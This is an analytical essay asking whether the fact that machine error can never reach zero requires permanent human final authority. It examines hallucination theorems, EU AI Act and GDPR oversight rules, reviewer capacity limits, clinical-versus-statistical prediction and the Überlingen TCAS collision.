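# Does a nonzero machine error rate imply a permanent need for human oversight?

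## The argument and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement in which a person monitors, checks, corrects or can stop an automated system. For example, a radiologist may read scans alongside an image-analysis program, or a clerk may correct the figures that software reads off a page. One common reason for oversight is that AI systems make mistakes, some of them serious, and a person might notice in time. Many people also argue that because these mistakes will never stop entirely, people must always make the final decision.

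Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. No one can bring a machine's error rate down to zero.
2. Some of the errors that remain do serious harm.
3. A person with the final say would catch errors that the machine leaves.
4. So people must keep the final say, permanently.

Few people dispute premise 1. Some of its defenders cite impossibility theorems, but ordinary experience with software is enough to make it plausible. Premise 2 is hard to deny for any task that matters. The problem is line 4, which combines three separate claims: that someone or something should check the machine's work, that the checker should be a human whose decision stands, and that this should never end. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

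### A firm and its invoices

This example uses an invented firm and invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. The firm's model (a trained AI program) enters 100,000 invoice fields a month, such as supplier names, dates, amounts, tax codes and bank details. A clerk can check any field against the scanned invoice and change it, and whatever the clerk types goes into the ledger.

The model will misread some fields, and a wrong bank account number can send a payment to a stranger. That is a good reason to have some check, though not necessarily the clerk. A second program could compare each account number with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices, or the firm could have two people type in the riskiest fields separately and settle every mismatch against the scan. Premise 3 compares the clerk with no check, so it can be true even if some other check would catch more errors.

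Catching errors also does not require final authority, the rule that when person and machine disagree, the person's decision stands. A clerk without that authority could flag a doubtful field, and someone else could check the invoice to see whether the clerk or the model was right. Conversely, the finance director may have the power to overrule the model or switch it off, but never look at a single field.

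The claim that oversight will always be needed is the most demanding one in the argument, and premise 1 supports it less than it seems to. The firm enters 1.2 million fields a year. At an error rate of one in fifty, 24,000 of them are wrong; at one in a million, about one is. Premise 1 is true in both cases. To conclude that oversight must never stop, the argument also needs an unstated premise that a person's final say is worth having at every error rate above zero. Premise 3 as stated does not establish this, because people also make mistakes when they correct things. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar on oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. If the model improves enough, a given clerk's wrong changes will outnumber the right ones.

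### Counting errors

The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of a machine's outputs that are wrong, for a stated task and a stated unit. If 1,000 of the firm's 100,000 fields are wrong when they leave the model, *e* is 1%. The system error rate is the share still wrong after every check, human or machine. Suppose the clerk corrects 700 of the wrong fields but spoils 100 that were right. The ledger then contains 1,000 − 700 + 100 = 400 wrong fields, a system error rate of 0.4%. Because checks can both remove and add errors, *e* alone does not determine how accurate the ledger is. Suppliers and tax inspectors see only the errors in the ledger, so an argument for keeping the clerk on grounds of accuracy has to rest on the system error rate.

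The unit used to measure an error rate matters more than people tend to expect. If each invoice has ten fields, the firm handles 10,000 invoices a month. A 1% error rate per field could mean that 100 badly scanned invoices are wrong in all ten fields, so 1% of invoices contain an error. If the errors are independent instead, the share of invoices with at least one wrong field is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Both figures are correct, but anyone selling the model will quote the rate per field, while competitors will quote the rate per invoice. Comparing a clerk's error rate per invoice with a model's rate per field is worthless. Both units also count a misspelt street name the same as an extra zero on a payment.

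Errors that occur at the same rate can also have very different effects. Random errors share no pattern. The model might read a smudged 3 as an 8 on one invoice and drop a digit from a reference number on another. Systematic errors share a cause that produces the same mistake whenever it is present. For example, if a large supplier prints its pre-tax total where other suppliers print the after-tax total, the model might enter the wrong figure on all 500 of that supplier's invoices. Random misreadings of amounts partly cancel in the monthly total because some are too high and others too low, but these 500 errors all make it too low. The firm can fix all 500 once someone spots the cause, whereas it has to find random errors one at a time.

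This affects premise 3, because "a person would catch errors" may be true of one kind of error but not the other. A clerk who checks invoices one at a time might find each pre-tax total plausible and approve them all.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People use "human in the loop" for many different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a "gate" if the system cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even if it has become routine. The person is a "switch" if the system goes ahead by default and they can step in to change or prevent the result.

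An influential scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts a computer that acts only if the human approves just one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. In Baum and Laux's terms, however, the first is a gate and the second is a switch, because only the second acts if the human doesn't respond.

At the invoice firm, approving each case would mean that no field reaches the ledger until the clerk accepts it. At five seconds a field, that would take about 139 hours a month, which is most of one person's working time and leaves little for reading the invoices. The firm currently uses monitoring with power to intervene, so entries go through unless the clerk changes them. The clerk can concentrate on large payments and new suppliers but never sees most of the fields.

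Auditing samples happens after the entries have taken effect. At the end of the month, an auditor compares 500 randomly chosen fields with the scans. If 100,000 fields contain 1,000 random errors, the auditor will find about five and miss about 995. Sampling therefore corrects very few individual errors, but it does provide an estimate of the error rate and works better against systematic error. If the ledger contains 500 pre-tax totals, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one, which may be enough to expose the cause.

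Baum and Laux distinguish monitoring from auditing by whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, not by how much time has passed. A clerk who reviews a whole day's entries before the firm releases any of them is still monitoring, because the clerk can stop each one. A month-end auditor can only change how the system behaves in future, for instance by having the model retrained. Baum and Laux add another mode, in which people set limits in advance, such as a rule that the model may never enter a new bank account number by itself. A person can have considerable authority this way without reviewing individual cases.

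Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of aggregate performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Large organisations may well want more than one of these. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, while a system designer watches many reports for signs that the model has drifted. "Keep a human in charge" could mean any of these people, and their catch rates (the probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong output) almost certainly differ.

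Some definitions of oversight require it to work. Baum and Laux count a person as a human overseer only if that person is systematically prepared, and in a position, to reduce the risks substantially. This makes sense for a regulator, because it keeps a bored employee clicking "approve" from passing as a safeguard. But it would be a mistake to judge the argument using such a definition, because it makes premise 3 true by definition. This report uses the word more broadly, so the bored employee counts as an overseer even if they do nothing to reduce the risks.

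### What European law requires

European Union (EU) law contains two rules about human involvement that are easy to confuse. The newer one is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

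The article partly resembles the numbered argument, since it assumes that some risk will remain after the engineers have done their work. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular where those risks "persist despite the application of other requirements". But the article gives no error rate above which a system needs oversight or below which the duty ends. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The duty applies to each system for as long as people use it, which is much weaker than a claim that every future system will need oversight.

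Article 14 does not, in general, require a person to approve each case. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, describes the duty in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. The drafters evidently knew how to require case-by-case approval, but did so only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

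The practical meaning of "effectively" remains open. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to test whether oversight is effective. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, which is cheap but may show nothing about whether anyone catches errors. An experiment can measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but it costs far more, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Without concrete standards, they warn, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant. The legal article requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it, so its drafters did not take premise 3 for granted.

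These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the main group of systems, those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

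The older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is already in force. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a gate, meaning a person in the chain of decision. They argue that a perfunctory gate could satisfy the rule's wording, so a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better. The EU's Court of Justice made the rule somewhat harder to avoid in the *SCHUFA* case, where it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

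The European Commission has proposed changing the structure of Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects to the proposal. The member states also seem reluctant, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position on the GDPR amendments but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

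Under Article 14, a safer system can justify lighter oversight, because the required measures depend on the risk. Article 22, however, would restrict even a program that never misjudged a borrower, because it would still be deciding "solely" by automated means. The machine's error rate therefore cannot be the only reason for the restriction.

The invoice firm almost certainly falls outside both articles, because typing up suppliers' bills is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses and entering an amount in a ledger is not a significant decision about an individual. The firm would therefore need some other reason to keep its clerk.

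## The case that unavoidable machine error requires a lasting human final say

One argument for a lasting human final say comes from mathematics. Since 2023, several papers have proved that language models (programs, such as those behind chatbots, that learn to generate text from large amounts of it) cannot avoid every error. Some writers conclude that people must stay in charge permanently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, as "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability". Because of this "theoretical inevitability", Cossio calls for "continuous human oversight" wherever models do critical work.

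Other arguments for a lasting human role are based on the volume of machine output or the strangeness of machine mistakes. They don't depend on a theorem, and I think they are harder to dismiss.

### The diagonal argument

Cossio relies on a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Because truth in the real world is hard to define, the paper works in a "formal world", where a function *f* gives the one correct answer to every question. The function is computable, meaning that some program could work out every answer given unlimited time and memory. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if it gets at least one question wrong no matter how much training it receives.

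The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It runs as follows:

1. List every model in some family, in every state of training: after no examples, after one example, after two, and so on.
2. List every possible question.
3. Draw up a table with a row for each model state and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
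4. Go down the diagonal, and define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

In this small example, the correct answer is always the diagonal entry plus one:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 2 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **1** | 6 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **5** |
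| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Each model gets one question wrong, and adding a fourth model would not help, because it would get question 4 wrong. The argument requires a family of models that a program could list in order. According to Xu and colleagues, all existing language models belong to such a family.

A stronger version makes the correct answer to question *n* differ from the answers of models 1 through *n*. Model 1 is then wrong about everything and model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, so every model makes infinitely many errors. The argument also applies to a family of one, so for any computable model there is some *f* that it gets wrong infinitely often. A model cannot remove all its errors by checking its own work, because a model with a self-check is still a computable model.

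Xu and colleagues infer from this that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without "external aids like guardrails, fences, knowledge base, and human control". (A fence is a list of tasks that nobody should fully automate.) They call the human role "paramount because human values are arguably more complex than validity". They argue that decisions about human life call for empathy and ethical judgement that may be impossible to compute. This may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem and would apply equally to a model that never got a fact wrong.

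### Facts that appear only once

The diagonal argument gives no error rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives one for a narrower class of models and facts. The result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibration.

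The facts in question follow no pattern, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Someone who has not seen such a fact cannot work it out. A classic statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how often the next fact will be one that the sample missed. A calibrated model must therefore put about that much probability on statements it has never seen. Since false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. In its simplest form the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

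hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, *F* is the number of true facts of this kind, *H* is the number of possible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms in the formula are usually tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

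This is a large error rate, but Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that it makes hallucination inevitable. The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about systematic facts such as sums. Developers can also train a model further after pretraining, which reduces hallucination but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the bound, notes that without one of the simplifying assumptions, the error term grows with the training corpus until the bound guarantees nothing.

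Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason in their paper why models that work from a source document, as the invoice firm's does, must make things up, because a check against the document could filter out the inventions. An amount on an invoice may appear nowhere else, but the model can read it off the page.

### What the theorems leave open

The diagonal proof constructs a function designed to disagree with the models, and a model could fail on that function while reading the bank account number on every invoice correctly. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, with probability 1/2 of picking 1, 1/4 of picking 2, 1/8 of picking 3, and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of picking one is about one in a million.

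Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that, given enough good data, a suitable training method can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. The two theorems are consistent because the infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can be ones that almost nobody asks. They argue that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice result from the data or the algorithm.

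This reply is itself rather theoretical. The proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers, so it needs a vast number of examples. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty characters. The proof also assumes that the training answers are correct and that future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not recommend the method. They answer Xu and colleagues by showing that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, but do not establish that any real model's rate is negligible.

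The argument also faces the difficulty that diagonalisation works on people. If the correct answer to every possible question is defined to differ from the one the clerk would give, the clerk is wrong about everything. Computability matters only because it guarantees that the new function is computable too. If human thought is computable, which some philosophers dispute, the theorem covers both the clerk alone and the clerk working with the model. Even if it isn't, people do no better on the hard problems that Xu and colleagues list. One is to write out every string of a given length using two characters. At length 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, too many for a clerk or a model to write out.

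Xu and colleagues' theorem covers models that learn only from examples of questions and answers. It stops applying when a model gets information about the correct answers in some other way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a database or search engine could supply this information, as a person could, but they consider it an open problem whether such aids can work at scale. The theorem therefore gives a reason to connect a model to outside information, and people are one source among several.

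Uncertainty in the data limits human reviewers in the same way. Suppose a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, and nothing else on the scan makes either more likely. Any reader who has only the scan, including the clerk, will be wrong half the time on such digits. The clerk can do better by phoning the supplier, but only because the supplier knows something that isn't on the scan.

### Declining to answer

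Models can also avoid some errors by abstaining, or declining to answer when they might be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which have had only pretraining. Their simple counterexample to inevitability is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't much use.

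Models guess more than they should, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

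Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers, but they point out that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. That is a weak guarantee of error. The practical objection to abstention is that somebody still has to handle the questions the model declines. If the model leaves 2% of the firm's 100,000 monthly invoice fields blank, the firm may well want a clerk to fill in those 2,000. That is a much smaller role than having the final say on all 100,000.

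### Errors in a changing world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable but rejects much of the 2024 proof. Real inputs and outputs have finite lengths, so in theory a large enough training set could contain every case. Many questions also have more than one acceptable answer, and "I don't know" should not automatically count as an error. Bowen Xu agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become very rare when future inputs resemble the training data.

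In what Bowen Xu calls an open world, a system faces tasks that nobody specified in advance and conditions that past data may not reflect. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which concludes from long experience that food arrives every morning, until the day the farmer kills it. Abstaining on unfamiliar cases does not fully solve the problem, because a useful system has to go beyond its examples. A system that has learned that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2 even if that calculation is not in its records.

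This version of the argument supports a lasting check better than the diagonal theorem does. An error rate measured last year is evidence about last year's invoices. If the government changes the tax rules, or a large supplier redesigns its bills, a model that has been accurate for three years may start making the same mistake every day. A record of past accuracy can't entirely remove the need for someone or something to notice such mistakes.

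It doesn't follow that the clerk should overrule the model field by field. A monthly audit might detect the change sooner than a tired clerk, and an automatic alarm might detect it sooner still. As Bowen Xu stresses, people generalise wrongly too, so the clerk may keep applying last year's tax code, as the model does. A person who reads the news has an advantage when the rules change, but so would a program that receives updates from the tax authority. Xu advises tolerating some hallucination, building systems that adapt, and making their errors intelligible to people.

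### When output outgrows review

A different argument is that models will improve, but that this may not be enough. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, illustrates it with a hypothetical drug regulator. The agency reviews 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, or one a year. AI then helps companies submit 100,000 applications a year, while better screening cuts the agency's error rate to 0.01%. The agency now approves ten harmful drugs a year, even though its error rate is ten times lower.

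The example is effective, but it leaves out the benefits. A hundred times as many applications might also bring many more good drugs, and a patient taking a newly approved drug would probably be safer than before. Naito replies that in fields where errors are disastrous, society's tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. I think this is right for some harms, such as the release of a dangerous virus, where a single failure can affect everyone. It is less convincing for harms that come with proportionate benefits.

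Naito also claims too much when he cites Xu and colleagues to argue that, because errors never disappear entirely, expected losses will rise without limit if volume grows enough. This is true if the error rate stops falling at some level above zero, but their theorem does not establish that it does. Suppose that each year volume doubles and the error rate falls by two thirds. The rate never reaches zero, yet the number of errors falls by a third each year. Whether harm grows depends on whether volume rises faster than the error rate falls, which has to be measured.

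The more careful version of the argument is about reviewers. In a later paper, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, counts undetected errors as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the machine error rate (*e* in the notation used so far) and *d* is the catch rate. Proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *L* is the time that a reviewer needs for each output and *C* is the total reviewing time available. If the load *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must either skip some outputs or hurry through all of them, and in both cases the catch rate falls. Naito cites evidence from American patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

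Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI-drafted safety reports a month. Each takes two hours to review, so reviewing them all takes 2,000 of the staff's 2,400 hours. If 5% of the reports, or 50, contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of these, 10 get through.

A better model now halves the error rate to 2.5% and makes drafting so easy that 3,000 reports arrive each month. The review load rises to 6,000 hours. The staff review 1,200 reports properly and sign the other 1,800 unread. Of the 75 faulty reports, they catch 24. They miss six in the reports they review and sign another 45 unread, so 51 get through, five times as many as before. If the office could review everything, only 15 would get through, so most of the increase comes from the shortage of reviewers.

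Naito shows that hiring cannot keep up indefinitely if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. At 30% annual growth, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Such growth is plausible where anyone can submit. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

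Naito concludes that review becomes nominal once volume stays above capacity. Reviewers keep approving and reporting their throughput as usual, so the institution appears to work. Turnover could make this worse. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that if overloaded experts resign, their junior replacements may trust AI-generated content more and sign it off faster.

I think this undermines the usual argument for a human final say at least as much as it supports it. In the example, the staff still catch 24 faulty reports a month, which is a good reason not to dismiss them. But they have final authority over all 3,000 reports, and that authority achieves nothing for 1,800 of them. A model with an error rate of 0.33% would let through the original 10 faulty reports with no reviewers. Naito's formula also leaves out correct reports into which reviewers introduce errors,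 so it slightly overstates how much reviewers help.

Naito's own remedy, in *The Supervision Paradox*, is to limit AI output to what people can process. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limits on how much each verified person can submit, with extra waiting time for unusually long or complex submissions. In a simulation with assumed figures, these measures delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Naito describes the proposal as a way to gain time and the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

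The argument is also limited to fields where errors do great harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people bear the responsibility and anyone can submit work. Patent examination meets these conditions, but the invoice firm does not, because outsiders cannot flood it with genuine bills and much of its work can be checked mechanically. Naito assumes this human responsibility, so the argument cannot show that people ought to have the final say. It shows that a meaningful final say would require an institution to turn away or delay some output. An institution unwilling to do that could put the money into better models and automatic checks instead. Naito objects that each automatic check would need checking in turn, a claim that deserves separate treatment.

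### Unfamiliar mistakes

Reviewers may also look for errors in the wrong places. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that institutions have spent centuries adapting to human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. These safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. They cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, become more common when people are tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance.

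Schneier and Sanders argue that language models err at seemingly random times and on any topic, and that their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A model may solve a calculus problem and then produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. An employer can reasonably assume that a junior accountant who explains depreciation correctly also knows what an invoice is. They think such inferences are unsafe with a model, so success on hard cases is a poor reason to stop checking easy ones.

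The essay offers examples but no measurements, though how far machine and human errors differ is an empirical question. It also dates from January 2025, and developers have greatly improved their models since then. Some of the oddities also have identifiable causes. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. Overconfidence also depends partly on training. A chart in their paper shows that GPT-4, an earlier model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before a later stage of training and less well calibrated after it.

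Even if Schneier and Sanders are right, the consequences for human review are mixed. Anyone who reads the sentence about cabbages will spot the error at once, which favours human review. But if errors can turn up anywhere, a reviewer with limited time cannot concentrate on the hard cases and needs to read far more. Neither of Schneier and Sanders's own proposals gives a person the final say on every output. They recommend new safeguards suited to machines, such as putting the same question to a model several times in different words and combining the answers. They also want to confine AI decision-making to uses that suit its actual abilities.

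### One fault in many places

When many organisations use the same model, they share its faults. Suppose a thousand firms each have a clerk who types in invoices, and each clerk has a 1% chance of wrongly entering pre-tax totals for a certain supplier. On average, ten firms will have the problem. Now suppose all thousand firms use one model, which has a 1% chance of the same fault. The error rate and the average are unchanged, but there is a 99% chance that no firm is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. A tax authority could deal with ten bad sets of accounts far more easily than with a thousand at once.

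These faults can stay hidden for a long time and then surface together. Naito notes that a single incident can reveal the same error throughout a process. That is alarming for whoever has to repair the damage, but it also means the error may need to be discovered only once.

This is a decent argument for having people watch the model in many places. If each of the thousand firms keeps a clerk, and each clerk independently has a 2% chance of noticing the wrong totals, somebody will almost certainly notice. Whether anyone then reports the fault matters much more than the clerk's authority over the ledger. If the clerks who notice correct only their own firms' books, about 980 firms will keep recording the wrong figure, whereas if one of them tells the developer, a single repair can fix it for everyone. The clerks' chances may not be independent, though, because a pre-tax total that looks plausible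 to one clerk may look plausible to all of them.

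## The case for judging machines by the human error rate

People make mistakes too, including whoever has the final say. On the comparative view, a machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with those of the alternatives. An organisation should choose whichever arrangement leaves the fewest errors, or the least harmful ones, whether a person alone, a machine alone or some combination. It should keep human oversight for as long as oversight improves the result.

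Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that critics should measure AI against current practice, which Inzlicht thinks is far worse, rather than against "some platonic ideal." The essay is a reply to *AI Snake Oil*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack the use of AI to predict things like who will reoffend. Inzlicht argues that somebody has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive-care bed, and that refusing to predict makes the decision arbitrary.

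Sometimes, if a machine doesn't do the work, nobody will. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, representing defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The interviewees wanted mandatory human verification of AI output, but Cheong and colleagues call it simplistic to claim that a person must check every output by hand. Some defenders in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients. If nobody has time to listen to a client's recorded jail calls, an imperfect transcript may be better than none. Legal citations are different, because looking one up is quick and a fake one can ruin a case. By April 2026, one tracker listed 1,345 incidents in which courts had identified fabricated citations. The comparative view could easily support checking every citation and only a sample of the transcripts.

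A machine's lower error rate is not enough reason to use it without a human, because a human who checks its work may still reduce errors. Suppose the invoice clerk would get 2% of fields wrong when typing from scratch (an invented figure, since measured rates vary with the task), while the model gets 1% wrong. In the earlier example, the same clerk cut the model's error rate from 1% to 0.4% by checking its entries. The firm should therefore have the clerk check the model's entries instead of typing them from scratch.

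### Clinicians and formulas

The comparison is much older than modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' judgement with simple formulas, including predictions of who would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Many of the rest were near ties, where the formula is still the better choice if it costs less.

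Meehl also saw the best argument for letting people overrule a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. But people with the power to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often.

If the formula gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions wrong, an expert who reverses only 20 genuine broken-leg cases cuts the errors to 80. If the expert also reverses 60 others on a hunch, and the formula was right about 90% of those, the hunches fix 6 errors and create 54. The total is then 128, worse than the formula alone. The expert's knowledge was useful in both scenarios, but the result depends on whether the expert can tell good reasons for overruling the formula from bad ones.

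### Five ways to settle a disagreement

In *When Humans and Machines Disagree*, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022) applies the comparative view to regulation. It objects to rules implying that, whenever the two disagree, "the machine is necessarily wrong and the human is necessarily right". It criticizes Article 22 of the GDPR and the then-proposed AI Act, among others, on these grounds. This is a little unfair to Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not assume that people will be right when they override a system. The criticism works better against a general rule that gives humans final authority.

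The firm does not want to abolish human review, and considers it appropriate where safety is at risk and an objectively correct answer exists. But it offers five arrangements, of which only some give the person the last word:

| Arrangement | Who prevails | Examples | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine ranks candidates and a person selects | Job interviews, college admissions | The machine separates strong from weak well, but the final choice involves intangibles |
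| Human over the loop | The machine acts first and a person can quickly reverse it | Blocking a bank card, emergency braking | Delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to see and undo |
| Machine authority | The machine | Stopping an infected email, pulling over a truck whose driver is asleep | A human error would do far more harm than a machine error, or the person may be impaired |
| Equality | Whichever of them raises the alarm | Sending a mole for biopsy | Both are accurate but make different errors, and misses are much worse than false alarms |
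| Hybrid | A person, after a second look if the two clearly disagree | Reading mammograms, finding privileged legal documents | Misses and false alarms are both costly |

The mole example shows why counting errors is not enough. Suppose a doctor and a machine both examine 1,000 moles, 60 of them cancerous. Each misjudges 10% of the cancerous moles and 10% of the benign ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor always decides, 6 cancers go undetected and 94 people have a needless biopsy. If either can order a biopsy, missed cancers fall to 0.6 on average, but needless biopsies rise to about 179. Total errors nearly double, but the change is still worthwhile if missing a cancer is worse than about 16 needless biopsies, which it surely is when a doctor can shave off the mole in minutes.

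Debevoise & Plimpton recommend the hybrid arrangement for mammograms because breast biopsies are more invasive. The machine sorts the scans, and a radiologist reads the suspicious ones without knowing how the machine classified them. If the machine classified a scan as cancer with high confidence and the radiologist sees none, a warning prompts the radiologist to look again, but the radiologist can still overrule the machine.

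The firm wrote that AI tools often did worse than doctors on mammograms, but newer evidence is more favourable. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. Low-risk scans in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two. The trial is good evidence for using fewer radiologists, but it did not test screening without any.

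### When a collision warning overrules the controller

Aviation has the clearest precedent for machine authority. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are about to collide, their systems coordinate to issue resolution advisories, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of the warning equipment. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew complied,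 but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would almost certainly have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if both crews had ignored it, because the controller had given the Boeing no instruction and it would have stayed level. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. A clear rule about which to obey would therefore have been very valuable even if it had favoured the controller, but there were good reasons to favour TCAS. It tracks both planes almost continuously and coordinates their avoidance manoeuvres, while the controller's radar picture updated more slowly and his attention was elsewhere.

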